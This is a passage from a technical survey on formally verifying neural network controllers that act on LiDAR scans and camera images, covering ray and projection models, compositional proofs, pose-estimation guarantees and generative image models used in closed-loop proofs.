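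| 61 | 2 × 64 and 2 × 128 | TD3 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

The largest setup that Verisig could handle used 41 rays, out of 1,081 in a full scan, and even then two slices did not finish within 24 hours. The number of units in a controller did not reliably predict how hard it was to verify. One of the 128-unit TD3 controllers was the quickest to verify, while several smaller networks took longer or failed. In simulation, two of the difficult controllers produced very different paths from slightly different starting points, which suggests that sensitivity to the input matters more than size.

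Only about 10% of the computing time went to the network, so a faster network verifier would have saved little. Most of the rest went to the observation model and, to a lesser extent, the car's motion. There were few branches, between 1.15 and 2.83 per slice on average at 21 rays, but the slicing that kept them few added to the computing time. At 3.3 hours per slice, the 41-ray proof took about 330 hours on a single core for seven seconds of driving.

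### Tracks built from five kinds of segment

Such a proof gets harder as the run gets longer, because approximation errors accumulate and branches multiply. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) avoided long runs by dividing the track into five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree left and right turns, and sharp 120-degree left and right turns. Together, separate proofs for each kind cover any track built from them.

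The idea comes from program verification, where one proves that a piece of code started under a precondition P always ends with a postcondition Q true. Here P is a pre-region, a box of states in which the car may enter the segment, and Q is a post-region at its end. Two conditions have to hold:

- From every state in the pre-region, the car reaches the post-region within a bounded number of steps without hitting a wall.
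- The post-region of every segment lies inside the pre-region of every possible next segment, once both use the same coordinates.

If the car enters the first segment inside that segment's pre-region, it enters the second segment inside the second pre-region, and so on for any number of segments. The argument also proves that the car completes any finite track, and so doesn't stop partway.

The car has to infer from the scan which segment it is in. Another set of small networks, the mode predictor, detects when the car has left a segment and selects the controller for the next one. The mode predictor can be wrong. For example, at the start of a long sharp turn, the corner may be out of LiDAR range, so the scan looks the same as in a straight hallway. The proof includes the mode predictor in the loop and covers whatever the car does under the wrong controller until the prediction changes.

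An algorithm uses simulated runs to find the pre- and post-regions. It looks for boxes that exclude states known to lead to a crash and that match the observed transitions between segments. The resulting pre-region is small and is the same for all five segments. The car must be between 75 and 83 cm from the left wall, with a heading in a range of about a third of a degree and a speed of exactly 2.4 m/s. The region is 24 cm long along the track because the controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, so the car can travel up to 24 cm into a new segment before the controller detects it.

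This delay accounts for most of the computing time. Each kind of turn required 1,000 analyses averaging 5.8 to 12.2 hours with the delay, compared with 20 analyses of two to three hours without it. The 120-degree turns took longest because they have more open space, so more rays could hit any of several walls. Some analyses had over 70 branches and took more than 60 hours. Together, the four kinds of turn took about 36,500 hours of single-core computing, or 19 days on the 80-core machine that Ivanov and colleagues used. The networks accounted for about 5% of that time.

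A straight can have any length above a minimum, so no fixed number of steps covers every straight. The proof instead identifies a set of headings, speeds and positions across the hallway to which the car keeps returning. It first shows that the car reaches this set from the pre-region. It then shows that a car starting in the set returns to it after a certain number of steps, further along the hallway, without exceeding the post-region's limits on these three quantities. Proving the return took only a few minutes, and applying that result repeatedly covers a straight of any length.

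Compositional proofs remove the seven-second limit, but they require a lot of computation and cover only a very narrow set of starting states. They still rely on the ideal ray formula, which assumes that walls are exactly where the map shows them and that no readings are missing. Dividing the task also helped with training. Single networks with up to 256 units per layer never learned to complete a lap of an example track that the combined controller could drive.

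### Missing and mixed readings

The ray formula does not account for rays lost to shiny surfaces, which were the main cause of crashes when controllers from the 2019 study drove in the real hallway. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) includes these lost rays in the proof. Its observation model computes the ideal 21-ray scan, then uses a trained classifier to predict which rays go missing, based on the pose and the ideal scan. The model sets the missing rays to the maximum range of 5 m.

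The noise model uses a classifier because a neural network that generated the noisy distances directly would be a continuous function. Its output could not change from 1 m to 5 m without passing through every distance in between, so the proof would have to cover many scans that never occur. With a classifier, the verifier considers at most two cases for each ray and creates a branch if it cannot determine which applies. A second network, the denoiser, is meant to restore the ideal scan before it reaches the controller.

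Waite and colleagues proved that one of the 2019 controllers, combined with the denoiser, takes the first right turn safely from a 20 cm starting range. (They describe all 12 of the 21-ray controllers as previously verified, but the 2019 results show only seven, including this one.) The proof had to divide the starting range into 8,236 slices, each at most 0.025 mm wide, compared with 5 mm for the same controller in 2019. Each slice took an average of three hours, for a total of about 24,600 hours of single-core computing. The 2019 proof took about 90 hours, although on a different machine. The networks' share of the time rose to 42%, so they are no longer a minor part of the computing time once a proof includes a learned noise model.

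The classifier was trained on 115 runs in one real hallway. The version used in the proof reproduced the full pattern of missing rays in 87% of scans, measured on its training data because there was too little data for a separate test. For a given pose and ideal scan, it always removes the same rays. The proof therefore covers only the learned pattern of reflections, not scans in which other rays go missing.

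Other studies consider more varied faults but do not provide an exhaustive proof. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) drops five randomly chosen rays for an entire run and assesses the risk statistically. It describes this as a crude model, since a real ray can disappear and return during a run. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) monitors a controller from the 2019 study while it drives, with three or five rays missing or with noise added to the scan.

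Corners cause a different error because a real laser beam is a narrow cone. At the edge of an obstacle, part of the beam can hit the obstacle while the rest hits the background, and the sensor may then report a mixed reading, a distance at which there is nothing. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) identified beam spreading as the dominant distortion in its robot's LiDAR, which has a cone 0.625 degrees wide. It simulated this effect in training, along with missing returns and random range errors of about 2 cm. Mixed readings complicate a proof because they occur exactly where the ray model branches. In the hallway example above, the two branches give readings of 1.25 m and 3.13 m, and a mixed reading of 2 m matches neither. A verifier that replaced both branches with the whole interval from 1.25 to 3.13 m would cover the mixed reading, but its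 result would be looser.

### Replacing the ray formula with an error bound

The most recent proof for the racing car no longer computes the scan. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) still uses a 21-ray scan, which a neural network and a filter turn into estimates of the car's distance from a reference path and its heading deviation from that path. A rule then steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the sum of these two errors. The proof covers the car's motion and the steering rule, and bounds the estimation error statistically from recorded runs. The bounds differ between parts of the track because most of the error occurs near the corner.

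With 95% confidence, the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls for five seconds. The margin is smaller than the 30 cm in the 2019 proofs, but the starting area is larger, a 20 cm by 1 m box instead of a 20 cm line. Removing the ray formula also removed the branches that arise when a ray could hit several walls. Most of the remaining branches come from the steering rule, because a set of states with both positive and negative errors leads to both steering commands.

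To limit the number of branches, Geng and colleagues group similar ones and replace each group with one larger set. With at most 25 branches per step, the analysis took 49 hours and proved a distance of only 9 cm from the wall. A limit of 100 gave the full 20.95 cm in 109 hours. Raising the limit to 500 took 336 hours and did not improve the distance, because the car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branches appear.

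### Proofs about scans without a map

The closed-loop proofs above all apply to a known track or known kinds of segment, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has no map from which to calculate its scans. One alternative is to treat the readings as free inputs and verify only the network's next decision. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) checks, for example, whether a network could command a step forward when the scan shows an obstacle straight ahead and a free path to one side. This property applies in any building, but it covers only one step and only obstacles that a ray hits. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses seven rays 30 degrees apart and acknowledges that an obstacle may fit between two of them. At a distance of 1 m, neighbouring rays are 52 cm apart. Such gaps do not matter when there is a map, because the proof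 then uses the position of the walls rather than what the sensor detects.

The same approach can work with very large models if a small network makes the final decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a system in which a large vision and language model interprets the camera image and the instruction, then outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A safety network with two layers of 32 units combines this list with an 11-ray scan and chooses the action. Verification covers only the small network, but it has to hold for every list the large model could produce, so a misread image or instruction cannot invalidate it. At run time, a safety filter checks actions only in the parts of the input space that the verifier could not certify.

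The certificate is statistical. With a chosen probability, violations occupy at most a fraction ρ of the certified input volume. To bound how often the robot acts unsafely, Corsi and colleagues multiply ρ by the certified volume and by the highest probability density of the inputs the robot encounters. In a fixed building with noise-free rays, position and heading determine the scan, so the possible scans form a three-dimensional surface inside an 11-dimensional box. This surface has zero volume, so the density on it has no upper limit and the bound guarantees nothing. Sensor noise and varied surroundings spread the scans out and make the bound finite, but a large certified volume is still weak evidence about the scans the robot will encounter.

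## Camera models built from projection geometry

Unlike an ideal LiDAR scan, a camera image has no known complete formula, but geometry alone determines where an object appears in it. Runway lines and road signs have standard shapes and strong outlines, so their position in the image gives a controller most of the information it needs from them. Most camera models of this kind therefore cover simple scenes, often reduced to black and white.

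### From a range of poses to a range for every pixel

A pinhole camera admits light through a single point, so light from each part of the scene reaches the sensor along a straight line. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears

u = f·X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length divided by the width of a pixel. The same formula with the point's height in place of X gives the row. If the camera moves or turns, the model first uses a rotation and a shift to express the point in the camera's own coordinates.

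Suppose f is 800 pixels and a point on the runway edge is 15 m to the side and 950 to 1,050 m ahead. The point appears between 800 × 15/1,050 = 11.4 and 800 × 15/950 = 12.6 pixels from the centre. The edge is in pixel column 12 if the point is less than 1,000 m away and in column 11 if it is farther. In a black-and-white image, each of those two pixels can be 0 or 1, and this edge does not affect the rest of the row. The table compares this range of positions with the effect of other uncertainties at exactly 1,000 m.

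| Uncertainty | Position of the edge, in pixels from the centre |
|---|---|
| Distance, ±50 m | 11.4 to 12.6 |
| Sideways position, ±1 m | 11.2 to 12.8 |
| Heading, ±1° | −2.0 to 26.0 |

One degree of heading moves the edge by 14 pixels, so a verifier has to divide the heading much more finely than the distance.

Giving each pixel a separate range also discards the dependence between pixels. The real image has an edge in either column 11 or column 12, but separate ranges also allow an edge in both or neither. The computed set of commands then includes the controller's responses to images that the camera can never produce. Interval arithmetic is imprecise inside a network for the same reason.

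### A camera written as a ReLU network

Network verifiers accept ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions and so cannot exactly represent the division in the pinhole formula. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) describes the aircraft's state using the image positions of the ends of the runway's edge lines, instead of altitude, distance and pitch. This moves the division into the equations of motion, which the network verifier does not process.

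The last step is to determine which pixels a line passes through. A line enters a pixel if it crosses one of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, which can be checked from the signs of four linear expressions. Two of these expressions need products of coordinates, which the method supplies as an extra input. ReLU units can compare signs because a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The construction takes 68 units per pixel for each runway line, so a 16 by 16 pixel image with two lines needs 34,816 units. The controller that receives the image has 256 units, in two layers.

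The test case was an aircraft flying at a constant 25 m/s towards a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long, with its course already aligned. The controller sets the pitch rate every 0.1 seconds. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the image coordinates into 4,096 cells and built a graph of possible moves between them. The moves possible from a cell depend on how much the controller's command can vary within it, which is hard to compute. They therefore assumed a limit on the variation, checked the graph, and repeated the check with larger limits, ending at 1.1 radians per second. A network verifier then had to prove, cell by cell, that the camera and controller together respect the limit.

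Building and checking one graph took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds, and the network check averaged 76 seconds per cell. At that rate, all 4,096 cells would take about 86 hours. The published timings cover 100 random cells and the first 500. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe, but the safety property only requires the aircraft to avoid one unsafe region, at an altitude of 200 m with the pitch at 1 radian, for 20 steps (two seconds of flight). Their simulated landing took about 1,000 steps.

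### Regions of equal images and interval images

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a richer scene than two lines. They model the surroundings of a road-following drone as coloured triangles, as in computer graphics. The drone's state is its position, the camera always faces the same way, and the drone moves forward by at least a minimum distance at every step.

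One verification method relies on the fact that an image has a finite number of pixels. If the camera moves so little that every triangle corner stays in the same pixel, the rendered image does not change. An image-invariant region is the set of camera positions that produce the same image. The controller issues the same command throughout the region, so the verifier can run the network once and compute where that command moves the whole region. It then splits the moved region according to the images visible from there and repeats the process until every part has hit an obstacle or reached the target. The network can have any size or structure, because the verifier uses only its output.

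The method's weakness is the large number of regions it must handle, because even small camera movements change the image. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a corner 10 m away moves into the next pixel column whenever the camera moves 1.25 cm sideways. With 100 corners at that distance, some corner changes column every 0.125 mm on average. Habeeb and colleagues could prove safety and find collisions in scenes of around 100 triangles. The method also relies on nearby camera positions producing equal images, which happens because the renderer rounds each corner to a pixel before colouring the triangle. A real sensor averages the light that falls on each pixel, so pixels along an edge change gradually as the camera moves.

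*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses interval images instead of enumerating individual images. An interval image stores a lower and an upper limit for the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and it is sound if it contains every image visible from a region. A modified renderer computes it directly from the region and the triangles that make up the scene. An existing network verifier then finds which directions the controller could choose, such as left, straight or right. Each possible direction leads to a new region, and the resulting tree of regions covers every possible flight.

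If a branch of the tree touches an obstacle, the collision may be real or may come from the loose pixel limits. The algorithm traces the collision back to the part of the initial region that could cause it and computes a new interval image for that part. If the network can still output several directions there, the algorithm splits the part and tries again. It discards a part once the network can no longer output the direction that leads to the collision. With this refinement, the method proved safety and found unsafe flights in scenes with tens of thousands of edges. However, the method no longer treats the network as a black box, so the network's size now matters.

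### Pictures assembled from moving parts

Estornell and colleagues do not render a three-dimensional scene. They cut a picture into objects and move each one as the state changes. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, the first link rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates by its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first. Each object has a mask α that gives the share of a pixel it covers, and the final pixel is

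α × object + (1 − α) × background,

applied once for each object, from back to front.

The existing tool DeepG bounds the value of each rotated or shifted pixel between two linear functions of the angle or shift. It finds candidate bounds by sampling possible movements, then corrects them to hold over the whole range. A version of CROWN carries these bounds through the blending formula and the controller to bound the commands, which in turn give bounds on the next state. Because the pixel bounds are functions of the movement rather than fixed numbers, they preserve some of the dependence between pixels that an interval image loses.

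The controllers were six-layer fully connected networks that received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 brightness values. The table shows the time in seconds to bound only the image, on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card.

| Image size | Pendulum | CartPole (pole on a cart) | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
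| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

A hundredfold increase in pixels raised the time by a factor of only 7 to 36. The experiments computed reachable sets for several steps and compared them with sampled runs, but did not prove a complete task safe. The sets grew with every step, and grew most for the Acrobot's second link. They were also looser for larger images, but each image size had its own controller, and the controllers for larger images may have behaved less predictably. Estornell and colleagues consider the method suited to simulators, where the scene is made up of separate objects and the state is known.

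### Recovering the pose from an image

The same geometry can be used in reverse, to find the camera poses that could have produced a given image of a known object. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does this without a neural network, computing a set of poses that must contain the true one. The object is a flat shape made of polygons, such as a runway number, and the image is black and white.

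Before operation, the method divides the possible poses into boxes. For each box, it uses polynomial zonotopes to compute where every corner of the target can appear, and marks all pixels that the target could cover. When an image arrives, the method discards each box whose marked area is inconsistent with the image, then narrows the remaining boxes. The same bounded factors describe both the pose and the position of each corner, so a corner's observed position restricts the factors and therefore the pose.

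| Target | Image | Boxes | Boxes left | Time per image | Share of pose space left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30" | 200 × 200, synthetic | 5,979 | 42 | 2.8 s | 0.16% |
| Runway letter "R" | 200 × 200, synthetic | 3,966 | 29 | 2.1 s | 0.30% |
| Runway stripes | 200 × 200, synthetic | 1,405 | 31 | 2.1 s | 0.64% |
| Road sign, raw image | 640 × 480, real | 666 | 89 | 3.4 s | 5.5% |
| Road sign, noise reduced | 640 × 480, real | 666 | 49 | 2.1 s | 1.2% |

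The computed set contained the true pose for all 100 synthetic poses of the landing test and all 138 real images. Preparing the boxes for the runway targets took between ten minutes and two hours. The small volume percentages make the pose estimates look more precise than they are, because a pose has six coordinates. If the uncertainty shrank equally in all six, 0.16% of the volume would leave 34% of each coordinate's range, and 5.5% would leave 62%. For the road sign, whose distance was between 0.5 and 1.5 m, 62% would be an uncertainty of 62 cm.

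Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, aim for a trained network with a guaranteed error. They write the ideal camera as a network-like model with fixed weights, use it to generate training images, and test the trained pose estimator on a fine grid of poses. The estimator has four convolutional and three fully connected layers and receives images of 640 by 480 pixels. Their bound for poses between the grid points is

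error ≤ (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid step and δ is the largest distance between two poses that give the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. For a road sign seen from 350 to 1,500 mm away, the values are ε = 375.4 mm, η = 50 mm, δ = 0, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.165. The bound is 434 mm, and the corresponding bound for rotation is 21.8 degrees. For a scaled-down set of runway markings 1,200 to 4,000 mm away, the bounds are 2,033 mm and 31.5 degrees.

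The constants do not fit the measured errors. If L₁L₂ were 0.165, the estimates for two camera positions 1,000 mm apart, with the same orientation, could differ by at most 165 mm. At least one estimate would then be wrong by 417 mm or more, yet the largest error among the 1.58 million grid poses was 375 mm. Santa Cruz and colleagues state L₁ = 1 without deriving it, and no finite value can hold for a black-and-white image, because an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel. Also, δ = 0 comes only from comparing images at grid poses. The published figures are therefore measured errors with a margin added, and the proof lacks a valid L₁.

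In the experiments, the network was less precise than the best classical method but more reliable. Classical methods match corners in the image to corners of the target. On the road sign, the best of them had a median position error of 3.7 mm, compared with 57 mm for the network. But four of the five classical methods gave a usable answer for only 70 to 86% of the poses, and the fifth for 11%. The classical methods' rotation errors reached 82 degrees, since the sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. The network always gave an answer, and its rotation error never exceeded 11.5 degrees, partly because its training range excludes the ambiguous orientations.

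A valid error bound of either kind could serve as an input to a proof about the whole vehicle.

### Keypoints with a joint error limit

Many pose estimators first locate a set of keypoints, such as an aircraft's nose and wing tips, and then calculate the pose from those points. The pose depends on all the keypoints together, so giving each one its own error limit can be stricter than necessary. Suppose an angle is accurate enough as long as the errors of two keypoints differ by no more than 2 pixels. Separate limits would have to keep each error within 1 pixel, even though the angle would still be accurate enough if both points shifted by 5 pixels in the same direction.

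In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify a joint limit on the estimated positions of 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft. Their network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and takes colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. For each keypoint it produces a heatmap, whose brightest pixel marks the estimated position. Given a set of images, the verifier computes a set that contains all the heatmaps the network could produce. A mixed-integer program then searches this second set for heatmaps whose brightest pixels violate the joint limit. If there are none, the network is robust for that set of images.

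The images are a photograph, one to four copies of it with a person or vehicle pasted in, and all blends between them. The table shows the share of cases that Luo and Liu could verify, among those where the keypoints for the original photograph were acceptable.

| Permitted pose error | One object beside the aircraft, separate limits | One object beside the aircraft, joint limit | Four copies with an object overlapping the aircraft, joint limit |
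|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, and 4, 4 and 20 m | 47.5% | 99.5% | 51.6% |
| 5°, and 2, 2 and 10 m | 0% | 99.0% | 46.8% |
| 2°, and 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 0% | 71.6% | 20.9% |
| 1°, and 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 0% | 10.3% | 1.9% |

With the joint limit, a case took 9 to 37 seconds on average when the objects were beside the aircraft and 24 to 253 seconds when they overlapped it. Random testing found no violation in most of the unverified cases, so the low verification rates at strict tolerances come largely from loose bounds on the heatmaps.

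The certificate covers a person pasted into the image at a fixed spot, with varying opacity. It does not cover a person standing a metre further left, a range of camera poses or a moving vehicle, so it is much narrower than "robust to people near the aircraft". A linear approximation converts the permitted pose error into a permitted keypoint error, so the proof strictly applies only to the keypoints.

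### Light, texture, weather and unexpected objects

Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue for designing vision systems from data but verifying them with physical models, since learned substitutes for a camera have been tested only on samples. A geometric model has exact equations, but whether a real camera obeys them also has to be tested. When Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their model with a real camera, corner positions differed by about 3 pixels at 640 by 480 and by less than 1 pixel at low resolution. The landing model has no image noise, which its creators list as a limitation.

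Both pose-estimation studies reduced the influence of light by using an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness, and converting its output to black and white. Their guarantees allow a limited number of wrong pixels anywhere in the image. Ladner and colleagues set the limit at 1% of the image, or 3,072 pixels, based on observed noise. They also assume that noise never removes pixels along the target's edges, but acknowledge that weather may violate this assumption. If glare or fog hides a corner, the method can exclude the true pose. Santa Cruz and colleagues likewise do not cover large obstructions or global changes in illumination.

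To handle other objects in view, Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the possible poses into small regions and, for each region, mask out every pixel that the target could not occupy. They tested this with 27 regions and 1,320 camera frames. The guarantee still holds only if the clutter left inside the correct mask stays within the noise limit. If some clutter remains, the method may return several candidate poses, one of which must be close to the true pose.

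Luo and Liu model changes in lighting directly, but they vary brightness by at most 2 levels out of 255 and contrast by at most 1%, far less than the change when a cloud covers the sun.

Habeeb and colleagues defend the use of synthetic scenes by citing an earlier track experiment. In that experiment, 93.3% of runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, and 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe there. These results support using simulation to find faults, but they are weaker support for a proof, because about one in fifteen runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track.

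Texture is easier to include if the object is flat. A pinhole camera maps a flat surface to the image plane by a homography, a formula that also maps any pattern printed on the surface. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a road sign seen from a car.

A whole scene could be reconstructed from photographs. Gaussian splatting, for example, represents a place by many soft, semi-transparent coloured blobs. Abstract rendering would bound every pixel that such a scene can show from a range of camera poses, and Ladner and colleagues name it as another possible use of their image bounds. The blobs blend by the same kind of formula as Estornell's moving objects, but their front-to-back order can change as the camera moves, so a sound method has to cover every possible order. A reconstruction would add real shapes and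 textures, but it would keep the light and weather of the original photographs unless the model varied them too.

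## Trained image generators in place of the camera

Projection geometry determines where a runway edge appears in an image, but not how worn the paint looks or how the light falls on it. A network trained on example images can reproduce such details without a formula. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generator G that turns a state s and latent variables z into an image. They then joined it to the controller π to form one network:

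u = π(G(s, z)).

In the example, the image has 128 pixels, while the state and the latents together are only four numbers. Splitting the range of every pixel once would create 2¹²⁸ cells, far too many to check. Splitting each of the two state variables into 128 intervals creates 16,384. The verifier can then treat the joined network like any controller that receives the state. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a proof covers only the images that this generator can produce, not every image the camera could take.

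### The taxiing and braking benchmarks

Katz and colleagues tested the idea on an aircraft that steers along a runway. Cai and colleagues later tested it on an emergency-braking car, using larger images and more complex networks.

| | Aircraft taxiing | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance p from the centreline, heading error θ | Distance d to a stopped vehicle, speed v |
| Range of states | ±11 m, ±30° | 0 to 60 m, 0 to 30 m/s |
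| Image | 8 × 16 pixels, grey | 32 × 32 pixels, grey or colour |
| Generator inputs | p, θ and two latents | d and four latents |
| Perception network | Estimates p and θ | Estimates d |
| Control law | Fixed steering formula, once a second | Network with 400 and 300 hidden units, 20 times a second |
| Property | Stay within 10 m of the centreline and converge towards it | Stop before d reaches zero |

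The taxiing images come from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator and show the view from the right wing of a Cessna 208B. Katz and colleagues cropped and shrank them to match the input of an existing controller. The aircraft moves at a constant v = 5 m/s, and its wheels are L = 5 m apart from front to back. In each step of Δt = 0.05 s,

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ.

The steering angle is φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates.

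The braking car also moves in steps of 0.05 s. Its command u runs from 0 (brake released) to 1 (full braking), and

d′ = d − 0.05v and v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

Since the controller is given v, the image only needs to show d. The grey version uses convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. The colour version adds self-attention layers, which relate distant parts of the image and are harder to bound.

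### Training a generator that a verifier can handle

For taxiing, Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images along a 200 m stretch of one runway. They used them to train a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs the generator with a second network, the discriminator D. The discriminator receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts D to maximise

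E[log D(x, s)] + E[log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))],

where x is a real image and E denotes an average over the data and random latents. At the same time it adjusts G to minimise the last term, so the generator improves by producing images that D accepts as real. "Conditional" means that both networks receive the state, so an image must also match the position and heading.

Two photographs with the same p and θ can still differ, because the position of the centreline dashes in the image depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is. The two latents, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, represent this variation. All the images come from the same short stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

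The trained generator was a convolutional network, but most verifiers at the time needed plain ReLU layers. Katz and colleagues therefore distilled it into a network with four hidden layers of 256 units. They first trained the small network directly against the existing discriminator, but it suffered mode collapse, a common GAN failure, and produced only views between two dashes. Training it to copy the large generator's images worked better. The loss was the pixel difference between the two generators' images at random states and latents, minus a small reward for images the discriminator accepted.

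The small generator still produced artefacts near the edge of the latent range. Katz and colleagues restricted each latent variable to between −0.8 and 0.8 for verification, which keeps 64% of the original latent square. The restriction had little effect on how well the generator covered the training images.

### Measuring which real images the generator misses

To measure how much the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues looked for the generated image closest to each real image oᵢ, taken at state sᵢ:

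dᵢ = min over z of ‖G(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖.

The distance is Euclidean, computed over pixel values. Recall at a chosen distance r is the share of real images with dᵢ ≤ r. A network verifier solves the minimisation, so the result doesn't depend on sampling the right latents.

A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white. The error is usually spread over the image, and the same distance could come from 128 pixels each changing by about 9% of the brightness range. The distilled generator had clearly smaller distances than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match was for an image near the limit of the state range, and the runway's edge line appeared at a slightly wrong angle.

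Recall detects real images that the generator can't produce. It doesn't detect generated images that the camera would never produce, but these matter less for safety because they only make a proof harder. Katz and colleagues computed recall on the training images, so it doesn't show how well the generator covers new ones. It also weights all pixels equally, although a small shift of an edge line may affect the steering more than a large change in the grass. Katz and colleagues also ran the controller on real and generated images to compare its behaviour. Its estimates had similar errors on both, and the simulated paths from nine starting positions looked alike.

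### A generator without a physical state

Another way to train a generator is to use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a few latent variables and whose decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and latents that deviate from a chosen probability distribution. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this to front-camera images from a driving simulator. They label each image's latents with the control action recorded for it, enclose the latents of each action in a convex polytope, and join the decoder to the controller. The verifier then checks, for example, whether every point in the "left turn" polytope makes the controller steer left. Training on images with disturbances such as changed brightness or motion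 blur extends the check to those disturbances.

This check verifies only the controller. Because the decoder's inputs do not include the car's position or speed, the equations of motion cannot determine the next latents, so the check cannot show that the car stays on the road.

### A generator without latents

In *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latents and keep only the state. A world model is a network that learns to generate what an agent would observe in its environment. Theirs is deterministic, so each state gives exactly one image. It has three fully connected layers followed by three transposed convolutions, which enlarge a 12 by 12 grid to a 96 by 96 pixel grey image. It has about 31,000 parameters, which is small for a network that generates images of this size.

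The training data are 10,000 pairs of states and images, and the loss has two parts:

loss = weighted pixel error + λ‖π(G(s)) − π(o)‖².

The weights increase the penalty for errors in parts of the image that matter for control, such as the pole or the car ahead. An earlier version gave more weight to dark pixels, because the relevant objects were darker than the background. The 2026 revision uses saliency weights instead. The other term, the control-consistency loss, penalises the difference between the controller's commands for the generated image and for the real image o. It matters because an image can have a low pixel error and still show the pole slightly out of place. The term also makes the generator specific to one controller, so the generator should be retrained whenever the controller is.

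Geng and colleagues compared this model with a conditional GAN on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a pendulum, and braking. Their braking task uses larger images than Cai and colleagues' benchmark and starts only 6 to 8 m from the obstacle. Across tasks, the model's mean squared image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the GAN's, and the error in the resulting commands was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. The discrepancy between the simulated paths and the paths of the system with the real camera was 1.2 to 50 times lower.

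The earlier version also tested the control-consistency loss separately. For each run, it took the largest difference between the two paths at any step, summed over the state variables. It then calculated a bound on this difference that holds for a new run with 95% probability.

| Generator | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with latents | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.012 |
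| No latents, pixel loss only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| No latents, both losses | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.007 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the GAN, and the control-consistency loss reduced the remaining discrepancy by 9 to 24%.

### Latents tied to physical conditions

The stochastic world model of Akinwande and colleagues still uses latents, but they have physical meanings. In the colour braking experiment, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The training images come from the driving simulator CARLA, which records the altitude for each image. Training can therefore compare each generated image directly with the correct one, and needs no discriminator.

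The state and the latent enter the network at different points. A linear layer turns the state into a small stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that describe parts of the scene. Three stages then double the resolution until the grid measures 32 by 32. Only then does the latent enter, through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM):

FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z).

Here h is a feature map, and γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant, each giving one value per map. The network applies FiLM to the last feature maps and to the image itself. Both γ and β start at zero, so training begins with a generator that depends only on the state. Because the latent multiplies a whole map by the same factor, it can change brightness and contrast but cannot move an object. Standard verifiers can bound the product of γ(z) and h with linear inequalities.

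This design also limits how the generated image can change with the sunlight. For a fixed state, each pixel's value before the final squashing function is a quadratic function of the sun's altitude. A shadow that moves across the road as the sun rises would have to appear as one fixed pattern fading out while another fades in.

Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the GANs on held-out images. They report the root mean square error (RMSE) on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

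| Benchmark | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
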